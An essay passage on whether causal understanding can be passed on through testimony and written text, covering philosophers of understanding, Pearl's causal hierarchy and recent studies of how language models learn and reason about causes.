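The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people learn causal concepts as they learn to talk. In *Causality and Determination* (Anscombe, 1971), she lists verbs that express causal concepts, such as "push", "carry", "burn", "wet" and "knock over". A speaker who has mastered enough of them can add the very general word "cause". Most of these verbs describe what anyone can see. Others, such as "infect", express a causal hypothesis.

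On Anscombe's view, children inherit the concept of cause by learning causal verbs from other people, and nobody has to tell them what causation is. An adult says "You've knocked it over" to a child who has just knocked something over, so the child hears the verb right after doing what it describes. The view has more difficulty explaining infants who react to a push before they can speak, and the chimpanzees who stopped poking the useless hole once they could see the barrier. Perhaps the verbs name something children already notice, and then help them notice it in places where they wouldn't have looked.

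Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people can inherit ways of thinking from their culture, as well as things to think about. Her examples are imitation, language and the ability to work out what others have in mind, which she compares to literacy. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, explains how such inheritance could work. The bill of a male purple-throated carib, a hummingbird, grows to match the short, straight flowers it will feed on, though the growing bird has had no contact with them. Natural selection on its ancestors produced the match. Shea argues that culture can also store information of this kind, so that a child develops a skill suited to its surroundings by relying on knowledge it could never check in one lifetime. A capacity may therefore come from culture, rather than being innate or worked out by the child alone.

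The concept of cause is possibly a cultural product that people learn from others, as they learn to read and write, but the evidence for this is thin. Literacy is easy to recognize as a cultural product because whole societies have done without writing, whereas there is no well-known example of a society whose members lacked the idea that one thing can make another happen.

There is better evidence that culture shapes how people *use* the concept. Bender and Beller (2016), in *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition*, cite research on thermostats by the anthropologist Willett Kempton. Some people treat a thermostat as a valve, so they turn it up further to heat the room faster. Others treat it as a switch that turns the heating off at a set temperature, so they see no benefit in turning it up further. In other studies, changing only the wording used to describe an event shifted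 people's attention from the person who acted to the thing affected, and changed how much they blamed the person.

Bender and Beller go further and propose that culture partly constitutes causal cognition, though they say researchers have hardly explored how. They add that psychologists have tested infants' supposedly universal knowledge almost entirely on Western urban children. That narrow sampling weakens the case for a universal starting point, but it doesn't show that the starting point is cultural.

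### How much experience does a hearer need?

Hume called learning from what others repeat "education", and he thought that more than half of people's opinions came from it. Education can make someone believe in a connection that they have never observed. Wu suggests that education uses ideas whose basic materials the hearer may already have acquired in another way.

Hume thought that a person blind from birth could not get the idea of a colour from any description. Yet a blind person can learn from others that ripe tomatoes are red and that mixing red and yellow paint makes orange, and can draw correct conclusions from this. Much of what people do with the idea of cause can be learned in the same way, from a teacher's words. For example, someone who knows that frost kills seedlings expects that covering them will save them, and that pulling them up will not prevent the frost.

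It is hard to explain in words what it is to *change* something, because any explanation will use another verb of the same family, such as "make", "set" or "bring about". A hearer who knows none of these verbs will need each one explained with another, and so has to learn at least a few of them while watching or doing the things they describe.

A few first-hand experiences may be enough for a learner to get the idea of cause. Wu points out that for Hume there is one idea of necessity, which people apply to every subject, so they don't need a new first-hand experience for each. A child who has often seen what happens when a spoon falls off a high chair could use the idea gained that way to think about germs. On Menzies and Price's account, the child needs to have succeeded in doing one thing by doing another.

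Any child old enough to follow an explanation has pushed, dropped and spilled things for a year or more. This makes it very hard to test on people whether learning from testimony requires causal experience. A language model, an AI system trained to predict text, comes closer to being a hearer who understands the words without having had that experience.

Researchers can test whether someone who already has the general concept of cause also needs experience of the particular cause. The preschoolers with the blicket detector combined one sentence of testimony with a few demonstrations and formed a causal belief they could act on. Mrs. C in Los Molinas also had the concept, but what she already knew conflicted with Nelida's explanation.

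### Being told that something is so, and understanding why

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines that his house has burned down because of faulty wiring, and that he tells his young son this when the boy asks why. The boy now knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, but he has no idea how wiring could start one, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

Linda Zagzebski draws the general conclusion that nobody can hand understanding to another person. A good teacher can only recreate the conditions that produce it and hope that the student will get there. Allison Hills likewise thinks that understanding why something is so does not stand in the same relation to testimony as knowing why it is so. Someone who understands, she says, has the connection under their control and can do six things with it. Here they are for boiled water:

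| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation | Follows a nurse who says that the water is safe because heat has killed the germs |
| Explain it in one's own words | Tells a neighbour why the water is safe |
| Get from the reason to the result | Learns that heat has killed the germs, and concludes that the water is safe |
| Do the same in a similar case | Learns that heat has killed the germs in some milk, and concludes that the milk is safe |
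| Get from the result to the reason | Learns that the water is now safe, and suggests that heat killed the germs |
| Do the same in a similar case | Learns that heated milk makes fewer people ill, and suggests that heat killed something in it |

Mrs. B, who boiled her water because she trusted Nelida, could perhaps follow the explanation and repeat it. If Rogers was right about her, she would have struggled with the milk. The philosopher Stephen Grimm describes understanding a system as being able to anticipate how changes in one part will lead to changes in another, which is very close to having a causal model of it.

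*On Understanding and Testimony* (Malfatti) compares gaining understanding to learning to swim. A person may understand every word of the instructions and trust the instructor completely, but will still have to get into the water. *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (Malfatti, 2020) lists three arguments for the standard view that testimony can't transmit understanding. The first is that understanding takes more mental effort than knowledge.

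The philosopher Kenneth Boyd (not Robert Boyd, who proposed the cultural niche hypothesis) rejects the standard view in *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People get knowledge directly from testimony, although the hearer has to do something. The hearer must have the concepts needed to make sense of the words, and must treat the speaker as trustworthy.
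2. Understanding also requires the hearer to grasp how pieces of information connect, and nobody else can do that for them.
3. Some connections are so easy that anyone who makes sense of the sentence has already grasped them. If someone says that they left home early because of construction on the road, the hearer understands why at once.
4. What counts as easy depends on the hearer. An experienced boxer who hears that fighting a left-hander is like fighting a right-hander, except that she must counter the left, may understand immediately how to do it. A beginner would have to work it out, perhaps by sparring.
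5. So people can get some understanding directly from testimony, by fitting new information into connections they already grasp.

Kenneth Boyd does not think explanations can always pass on understanding. A newcomer won't understand quantum mechanics from reading a chapter on it, because they have too little background knowledge to relate it to.

The two sides agree about Pritchard's son and agree that the hearer contributes something, so part of the dispute is about whether to call it "receiving" understanding when a prepared hearer grasps an explanation at once. For the question of inheritance, it matters more how much preparation a hearer needs and whether the speaker can make up for a lack of it. Pritchard could have told his son that the wire in the wall got as hot as the cooker and set fire to the wood. The boy probably knows that cookers burn things, so each step would be easy for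 him. A patient teacher can often break a hard explanation into easy steps like these.

Hills could fairly answer that following each step is only the first of the abilities she describes. The boy would show that he understood if, a year later, he worried about an extension lead that felt hot. The philosophers' examples don't show how often people reach that understanding after an explanation.

The wheel experiment with written theories offers some evidence. Nearly half of the students who read the full explanation could state it afterwards, and about as many built a final wheel that fitted it. Together, these results cover two or three of Hills's abilities. The experiment did not include a different device that worked on the same principle, so it can't show whether the students could have used the explanation in a similar case. More than half of the readers could not state the explanation,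 even though they were university students reading about a simple object that they could test.

Hearers also decide whether to accept what they hear. Robert Audi, whom Kenneth Boyd quotes, compares a hearer's background beliefs to a trap door that normally stands open and shuts only when something sets it off, as happened with Mrs. C. The beliefs that let people make sense of a new explanation can also make them reject a true one, so someone with the wrong model may be harder to teach than someone with none.

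### Thinking that one understands

People tend to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this tendency in 2002 and called it the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

Their procedure is described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* and in Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Participants first learned a scale from 1 to 7, using sample explanations of a crossbow that showed shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They wrote out, step by step, how four of the items worked, and rated themselves again. Finally, they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

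People rated their own understanding lower after trying to write an explanation, but mainly for the workings of devices and natural phenomena. When Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, ratings fell little or not at all. So people aren't overconfident about everything. Someone who claims to know how to cook pasta can run through the steps and notice a missing one, whereas a person can use zippers for thirty years without needing to think through what happens inside them.

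Wilson mentions a rival explanation, *regression to the mean*, in which people who give an unusually high or low rating by mistake tend to give a more average one next time. This would pull high ratings down and low ratings up, so it could lower the overall average only if the researchers had mostly chosen items that people had rated too high. It also doesn't easily explain why ratings of procedures held steady. Still, Wilson notes that nobody had tested the possibility directly.

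In Wilson's own experiments, explaining some devices lowered people's ratings of how well they understood them, and lowered their ratings for devices they had not explained even more. But people evidently don't keep this lesson for long. A week later the illusion was at least partly back, both for the devices they had explained and for new ones, and explaining broke it again.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion of understanding arises partly because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Everyday English encourages this confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how the speaker uses radio waves. The first kind of knowledge is a procedure and the second is a causal model, and a person who has inherited only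 the procedure may sincerely report having both.

The illusion also affects opinions. In the experiments reported in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), people who had to explain in detail how a policy would work rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions afterwards. People who instead listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did neither. Giving reasons for a view is apparently much easier than explaining how one thing would lead to the next, and it exposes fewer gaps. O'Madagain and Tomasello's canoe owner, who can say why her knot holds, may therefore be less typical than one who can say only why she likes it.

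### Understanding spread over many people

Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach, in *The Knowledge Illusion* (2017), argue that people overrate their understanding because they don't separate what they know from what others around them know. Wilson remarks that almost everyone knows humans need oxygen, but few can say why. Those who can't are able to leave the explanation to doctors and physiologists, and still think they know it themselves.

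Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this with made-up natural phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they read that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to get hold of, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked. Because the phenomena were made up, the higher ratings can only have come from what participants believed about the scientists.

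Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. He thinks science succeeds because scientists have learned to draw on what other people understand. A chemist can use a spectrometer without being able to build one, as long as somebody else can and the chemist knows whom to ask when the readings look wrong.

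Besides a bare procedure or a causal model, a person can inherit a procedure along with access to somebody who has the model. Most people who boil their water in a city today are in this position. If the authorities changed the advice, a microbiologist could explain why, and residents could adapt without understanding much more themselves. Tukanoan women who let manioc rest had no such expert when the custom arose, because nobody yet knew about the remaining cyanide. Both groups might behave the same way and feel equally confident, but only the city residents could learn from someone else what would make their practice unnecessary.

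To draw on other people's understanding, learners must be able to tell who has it. Clients of Yi diviners also defer to specialists who they believe know how things work. The easier it is to get an answer, the stronger the illusion of understanding may become. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source.

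## Can written text carry a causal model?

A language model gets most of its training from text people have written, and during that stage it can't try anything. Judea Pearl used to argue that a system trained on such passive data could not answer questions about interventions, but in 2023 he withdrew part of the argument.

### What observation leaves open

Suppose a stranger to the invented village knows only that 78 of the 100 people who took the bark recovered, as did 42 of the 100 who did not take it. If all 200 had taken it, the same 78 would have recovered. The other 100 never took it, so for all the stranger knows, the bark might have cured or killed every one of them. The total could be anything from 78 to 178 people, or 39 to 89 percent.

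The true figure is 60 percent, and the stranger could calculate it by comparing patients of equal severity, assuming that nothing else affects both who takes the bark and who recovers. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points out that in a case with this structure, data on the three variables can neither confirm nor refute that assumption, so the stranger has to get it from another source.

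Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that such gaps are almost universal. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* covers structural causal models with a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of possible values, and no loops in which a variable affects itself. Suppose somebody knows everything on one rung of the ladder, such as the exact probability of every combination of observations, and nothing else about the mechanisms. For almost every model, another model matches it on that rung but differs from it on a higher one.

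"Almost" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions at all between association and intervention.

That part of the proof takes a model in which some variables depend on others and replaces it with one in which a single hidden cause sets all of them, with the same probabilities as before. An observer would notice no change, but acting on one variable would no longer affect the rest.

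Observation can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74 percent of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 percent of the others. Yet only 25 percent would survive if everyone took it, and 40 percent if nobody did. In another example, half of the patients who take a treatment recover, as do half of those who don't. But three quarters would recover if everyone took it, because the quarter of all patients who would recover only with the treatment never take it.

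A controlled trial may find no average effect because the treatment does nothing, or because it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the trial's averages, so they can't say whether a patient who took the treatment and died would otherwise have lived.

People can still learn about causes, because the theorem applies only to those whose data all come from one rung and who assume nothing further. Somebody who also has partial knowledge of the mechanisms, such as a healer who knows that severity matters, can sometimes work out the effect of an action from observations. The second part of the chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues explains how. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that even if a higher rung followed from a lower one, nobody could verify this statistically.

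### Pearl changes his mind

Pearl wrote in 2018 that children learn what actions do by playing with things, but that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data". He concluded that any machine that optimises some property of the data it has observed, without reference to the world beyond them, stays on the bottom rung of his causal ladder, where it can learn only associations.

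In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether he still thought so. Pearl had been testing ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*, which he and Mackenzie co-wrote. A captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire, and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first soldier had held his fire? After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the other soldier's shot would still have killed him.

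That is a counterfactual question, so a system limited to associations should not have been able to answer it. Pearl said he had overlooked the possibility that the training text would contain causal information. In his view, the restrictions no longer applied "because the data is text", and text may report interventions and counterfactuals. He compared ChatGPT to pupils of teachers who can't experiment and who learned from other teachers, who learned from books.

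Pearl kept some reservations about the ChatGPT of 2023. He thought that it had no causal model into which it could fit new knowledge, and that anyone who asked it about a problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations, would have to start prompting again from scratch. He said people are born with a causal template that they then update. According to a summary of the 2026 Making Sense podcast interview *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, he still thinks that more data and computing power alone won't produce the causal reasoning that human-level AI would need.

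### What one sentence adds

Suppose the stranger also reads a true sentence: "Last winter the elders made everyone who fell ill chew the bark, and 120 out of 200 recovered." If the same mix of people fell ill that winter, the stranger now knows that the answer is 60 percent. A longer table of takers could not provide that answer, because everyone in it chose for themselves whether to chew the bark.

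The stranger can work out a little more by combining the sentence with the table. People who usually take the bark account for 78 of the 120 recoveries, which leaves 42 among those who usually don't. The same number in this second group recover without the bark, so on average it does nothing for them. It might still help the people who usually take it. To rule that out, the stranger needs a report of a winter when nobody could find any bark.

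| What the stranger has read | Recoveries if everyone takes the bark | Recoveries if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The table of takers and non-takers | 39–89% | 21–71% |
| Also the report of the winter when everyone took it | 60% | 21–71% |
| Also a report that 120 of 200 recovered when there was no bark | 60% | 60% |

Even then, the stranger doesn't know whether the bark cured the woman who took it and got better, since it might save some people and kill just as many others. A writer can settle this too by stating that the bark is inert. Nobody can observe that a particular patient would have recovered without the bark, so the statement relies on a causal model, perhaps a chemist's. But a reader who believes it can answer questions on all three rungs.

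Pearl's new position is therefore consistent with the theorem. The stranger only read, but the sentences described what happened when somebody acted. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) makes the general point that a learner can passively observe data that describe interventions. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post about the interview, lists three kinds of such data: records of what people knew, what they did and what happened as a result; results of the learner's own actions; and descriptions of what causes what.

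### Knowing the diagram or reciting it

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, agree that text contains causal facts but deny that a language model becomes causal by learning from it. Their example is that air gets colder with altitude. Somebody could measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that altitude affects temperature, or could read the same fact in Wikipedia. They argue that understanding means learning from the measurements, not from the article.

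This seems to overrate measurement. A list of altitudes and temperatures is purely observational, so the person taking the measurements also needs assumptions to work out which one affects the other. The method that Zečević and colleagues suggest can find the direction only by assuming that the relationship is a straight line and that the noise does not follow a bell curve.

To explain how reading can produce correct answers, they define a *meta structural causal model* (meta SCM). Their example starts from the finding that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head.

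1. Start with a model of the world in which wealth increases both chocolate eating and Nobel prizes, and neither affects the other. Each country tosses three fair coins. The first decides whether it is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if the third does. Poor countries have neither.
2. In this world a quarter of all countries have many laureates. Among the countries that eat a lot of chocolate the share is half, because all of them are rich. If somebody made every country eat a lot of chocolate, the share would still be a quarter.
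3. Now add a model with only one variable, whose value is a diagram of the world just described. It has an arrow from wealth to chocolate and another from wealth to laureates. An encyclopedia article containing the diagram would be a real equivalent.
4. A reader who merely looks at the diagram sees no arrow from chocolate to laureates, and concludes that making countries eat chocolate would leave the share at a quarter.
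5. So an observation in the model of the article answers a question about an intervention in the model of the world. That makes the model of the article "meta" with respect to the model of the world.

The example proves that meta SCMs exist. The result is modest because Zečević and colleagues built the diagram to be correct, and the reader still has to get the figure of a quarter from ordinary data about countries.

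They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact appeared in its training text and giving it was the best way to reduce the training error. They say a proof would require identifying the process that put causal facts into the training text, showing that the true facts are the answers with the lowest training error, and showing that language models do give those answers. They consider the first two tasks infeasible or extremely hard, and tested only the last, with mixed results on the models of the time.

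If the conjecture is right, a trained network should fail on causal questions whose answers nobody wrote down.

### Learning how to experiment from records

In 2023, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether somebody could become a scientist by reading only a textbook about other people's experiments. They argued that it is possible in principle:

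1. An expert faces a system of linked variables without knowing the links. The expert sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the rest.
2. The expert then receives a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible, and uses the results to choose an action.
3. A learner studies many records of this and learns to predict the expert's next action. The opening routine is easy to learn because it hardly changes.
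4. The learner then meets a new system and may act on it. By running the routine, it produces the interventional data that it needs, so the theorem is no obstacle.
5. What remains uncertain is whether the learner can make use of results unlike any in the records.

To test this, they trained a neural network on records from systems of five variables, A to E, whose links changed every time. In the records, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. They then tested the network on systems in which E depended most strongly on D, and asked it to make E as large as possible. The network did nearly as well as possible. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value of E or going by correlations. In further tests, the network could do this only by intervening in the new system, not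 just by observing it.

In another version there were ten variables, but only five mattered each time, and a cue marked which ones. The network learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had not seen before. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a large language model trained only on text could apply an experimental strategy to new cases when its prompt included a few examples with explanations.

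The network inherited a method of finding out how a system works, but not a model of any system it encountered later. In the village, this would be like inheriting the habit of tossing a coin to decide who gets the bark. The conditions were favourable, though, because the experts behaved almost perfectly and the supply of records was unlimited. The network could also set any variable without penalty, whereas a healer can't set how ill somebody is.

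### Answering questions that nobody had answered

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested more directly whether a network can do more than recite. They generated 59,049 structural causal models, each with four variables and ten numerical settings that could be −1, 0 or 1, and invented a simple written language to describe them. Some strings listed the values that resulted from setting at most two of a particular model's variables. Others contained a counterfactual question about a model and the correct answer.

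They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol in these strings. For 1,000 of the causal models, they held back every string with a counterfactual question. When they tested the network on such questions about those models, its answers were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.24 for always giving the average answer. The network did just as well on these models as on the others, so it can't have memorised the answers.

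The network got from interventions to counterfactuals without violating the theorem, because all 59,049 models have the same simple form, with linear effects and the same amount of noise. In such a family, the results of interventions determine the settings, and the settings determine every counterfactual. Suppose Y is always 3 times X plus noise. Somebody with X = 2 and Y = 7 must have had noise of 1, so if X had been 4, Y would have been 13. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) shows that for a broad class of models, a counterfactual prediction reduces to this kind of calculation on observed values.

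The network could learn the common form from the models whose counterfactual answers it was given. It then applied that form to the models for which it had only reports. Text about some systems had supplied the assumption it needed to reason about others, much as a healer's teaching supplies the knowledge that severity matters.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained simple decoders to read each causal model's settings from the network's internal activity. The decoders were almost always right for one setting. For the rest, they were right 50 to 77 percent of the time at best, compared with 33 percent for guessing. In one case, the researchers altered the activity so that a setting's decoded value changed from 0 to 1, and the network's answers changed to fit the altered model. This suggests that the network used an internal version of the causal model to produce its answers.

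Recitation cannot explain what this small network did. Zečević and colleagues' conjecture could still be right, though, because it concerns language models trained on ordinary text. The network had two advantages over readers of such text. Every string was true apart from random noise, and each began with a code identifying the system it described.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives conditions under which an unmodified transformer trained only to predict also identifies causal structure. By the theorem, some such conditions are necessary, because prediction from observations alone would not determine the structure.

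### Which words make a difference

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) proposes a general explanation of how language models find causal structure in ordinary text. It relies on the *method of difference*, versions of which philosophers have described since the Middle Ages. For example, a person can find out which switch controls a lamp by flipping one switch at a time and leaving the others alone. Pietsch argues that training on text amounts to applying this method, because a large and varied collection contains many sentences that differ in only a few words.

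Suppose the training text includes a sentence that ends by giving "Hund" as the German for the English word "dog", and other sentences that each differ from it by one substitution. With "French" in place of "German", the last word is "chien". With "cat" in place of "dog", it is "Katze", and with "token" in place of "word", it is still "Hund". A network that ignored "German" would predict the wrong word in at least one of these sentences, and training would correct it. Pietsch thinks this also explains why developers look for varied text and delete repeated sentences, since repetition adds no new comparisons.

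He also applies the argument to false causes. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, and raincoats go with wet streets 95 percent of the time. A network that predicted wet streets from raincoats would sometimes be wrong, while one that predicted them from rain never would be, so training favours relying on rain.

But that works only if the text mentions the rain. If the village's records include severity, a network can learn that the bark makes no difference. If they omit it, the best predictor is whether somebody took the bark. Pietsch himself shows that the usual measure of training error is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text. A network trained on records without severity would therefore keep predicting that people who took the bark do much better than those who didn't, however many records it was trained on.

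Pietsch allows for this by requiring that the cases compared agree in everything else that matters, and he accepts that networks can go wrong when the text has too little variation. He adds that the structure in the text represents the world only if the training texts are "adequately chosen". The method finds which words make a difference to other words, so if everyone in a village writes that the bark cures, the word "bark" will make a difference to what comes next, even if the bark doesn't work.

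### Where people learn about confounders

In an early forum debate, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, participants discussed whether larger networks and more data would eliminate such mistakes. For example, people who wear shorts eat more ice cream, because both go with sunny weather. A network may learn this link without learning about the sun. One participant replied, with considerable uncertainty, that training resembles compression. On this view, keeping a separate link between shorts and ice cream becomes more wasteful as a network has to predict more about shorts, ice cream and sunshine, so larger networks should drop it.

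Compression may well help, but the theorem shows its limit. When two causal models fit all the observations equally well, preferring the shorter one requires an additional assumption about the world. It is often a good assumption, and human scientists make it too.

Another participant thought that people have an advantage over language models because babies constantly experiment, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits. Someone replied that this teaches babies about basic physics, but much less about uncertain relationships among three or more variables. The modern understanding of such relationships took centuries to develop, and people who haven't learned it from reading or lessons often make false causal inferences.

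The toddlers with the blicket machine are a partial exception, but an adult chose their trials, and the machine was reliable. People seem to learn poorly from experience when outcomes are noisy. European doctors bled patients for two thousand years, although they were intervening the whole time. Someone who knows to toss a coin to decide who gets the bark probably learned that from other people, many of whom learned it from books. So people and language models depend on much the same source for this knowledge.

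A human reader and a language model differ in what they can do after learning from text. The reader can test a claim about a coin by tossing it. A commenter on the forum post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* notes that a language model learns to predict a fixed collection of text, but has to know the consequences of its own actions once it works with users and the world.

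### Text that is partly false

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's strings contained no false theories, and Lampinen's experts knew what they were doing. Most writing mixes true causal claims with false ones. Zečević and colleagues point out that a model trained on whatever people have written will pick up untrue statements along with the facts, which would explain why its answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

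A village library might hold 100 accounts of the bark. Ninety describe it as a cure, nine are undecided, and one describes the winter when the elders made everyone take it. A network trained to match the frequencies in this library will write about nine times out of ten that the bark cures. Counting accounts is a bad way to decide whether it does, because all ninety may go back to one grandmother who had seen many takers get well.

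The odd account gives the number of people who did not recover and explains who decided which patients got the bark. A careful reader who knows that such details tend to go with reliable reports can give this account more weight than the other ninety together. A network could learn to do this too, if the library also contained books in which reports of that kind turned out to be right. But the library may also hold divination manuals, which explain how to check an answer too, by burning a second shoulder blade. To find out which manual to trust, somebody has to compare the manuals' answers with what happens when people act on them.

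## What current AI systems inherit and what they can find out

Many AI systems can now test some of what they have read by running programs and operating simulations. Researchers disagree about how much such systems can learn about causes by acting, and whether they need to.

### Three positions

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print and internet search, which all help people use what others have found out. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology on his website as one that changes how ideas travel from mind to mind. Farrell and colleagues also compare the models to market prices. A price sums up a great deal about how hard something is to produce, and buyers can use it without learning any of that. A language model similarly sums up a huge body of text, losing some of the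 detail.

On this view, people make the discoveries. They act on the world, build models of it and revise those models as evidence comes in. A language model, by contrast, only produces likely text, which is why it sometimes invents facts. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle find out the truth for itself, but in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from doing so and that making large models larger would not help. Farrell and Shalizi still held this view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

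David Silver and Richard Sutton helped develop reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems must learn mainly from their own actions. They think developers have used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will, and that human data by definition lacks new theorems and technologies. Human data also passes on human mistakes. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physics in terms of spirits, and if it never tested its ideas against the world, it would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

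Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measured results, such as a user's heart rate. If people instead judge an answer before anyone has tried it, the system can't discover strategies that the judges underrate. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

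Their main example is AlphaProof, which studied about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. So AlphaProof learned mostly from experience, but it inherited the proofs it started with. A proof checker also gives unusually good feedback. But a health assistant that learned from heart rates could have the same problem as the villagers with the bark. If healthier users follow more of its advice, the advice will seem to work even if it does nothing.

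Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, come close to a third position, that inherited knowledge is enough if a system can also act. Choosing a good experiment requires some idea of what will happen. Human scientists get much of that idea from reading, but a system that starts from nothing has to build it from its own trials. Cooper and Velasquez regard a language model as the closest artificial equivalent of a well-read scientist, because so much of its training text is about causes. The model can then correct what it learned from text by experimenting, much as a person can copy first and check afterwards.

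If Farrell and colleagues are right, models should do well on causes that people have described and badly on unfamiliar systems. Since they wrote, language models have found algorithms and mathematical proofs that surpass decades of human work, as *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. But a computer can check a proof or time an algorithm exactly, so these successes don't show how well models can learn about a system that gives noisy or misleading results.

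### Causes that people have already described

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the names of two variables and asked which one causes the other. They did this for over a hundred pairs from fields such as physics, biology and soil science. The models got up to 97 percent right without seeing any measurements, while the best earlier method, which used the measurements, got 83 percent. The names let a model draw on what people have written about the variables, which a method that uses only the measurements can't do.

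Kıcıman and colleagues found similar accuracy on datasets that appeared after the models' training had ended, so the models had not just memorised the test. But a new dataset can contain causes that people have known for a century. The models also made odd mistakes. GPT-4 told a toy shop owner that a rise in December sales might be due to the holidays, and suggested showing two adverts to two halves of the audience. The owner then showed the old advert in the newspaper and the new one online. GPT-4 recommended the new advert because it had brought in more money, overlooking that newspaper readers and internet users are different audiences.

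These models are now old, and researchers have moved on to tests that can't be answered from familiar names. Many use a situation with two independent causes and one effect, called a *collider*. Suppose that frost and slugs each strike a garden half the time, that either always kills the seedlings, and that nothing else does. If the seedlings are dead and there were no slugs, there must have been a frost. If there were slugs, they account for the deaths, and the chance of frost is still 50 percent. This effect is called *explaining away*, and here it makes frost 50 percentage points less likely when there were slugs than when there weren't.

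People tend to explain away too little. They also tend to think one cause is more likely when the other is present, even when told that the causes are independent. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared four models with 48 students on such problems. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly treated the causes as independent, but none showed every part of the explaining-away pattern.

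Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, repeated the comparison with more than 20 models. In some versions, they replaced every variable name with a random string of letters and digits so that a model could not use what it had read about the variables. Most models treated the causes as independent, and most explained away much more strongly than people, who did so by only about 10 points on average. Irrelevant text in the question made the models less consistent, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored their consistency.

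The people were not necessarily reasoning worse, because the task doesn't state how strong the causes are and so has no single right answer. Suppose that frost and slugs each kill seedlings only 60 percent of the time, and that other causes, such as rabbits, kill 40 percent of seedlings on their own. Explaining away should then make a difference of only 11 points. The researchers' analysis suggests that people allow for unmentioned causes, while most models stick closely to the causes in the description. That works in a test but could lead to mistakes in a real garden.

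A model may also have read things that conflict with what it is now told. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on short stories that went against common sense. In one, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, and losing sleep makes her happier. When asked whether one event in such a story led to another, GPT-4o often ignored the story and answered from general knowledge. It also did worse when a story mentioned effects before their causes. Human readers worked out the order of causes in over 98 percent of the stories they checked.

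GPT-4o did much better when it first drew a diagram of the causes in the story and the researchers read the answer off the diagram. When the researchers gave it both the diagram and the story, it made mistakes again. So it could extract the causal model from the story but did not reliably use it. All three models date from 2024, so the study is poor evidence about how current models handle such stories.

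### Machines that nobody has written about

The blicket detector can test both children and language models. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a text version in which a model puts objects on a machine or takes them off, one at a time, and learns whether the machine lights up. After at most 32 moves, the model says which objects are blickets. Depending on the rule, the machine lights up when any blicket is on it or only when all of them are. Under the second rule, testing each object alone never lights up the machine.

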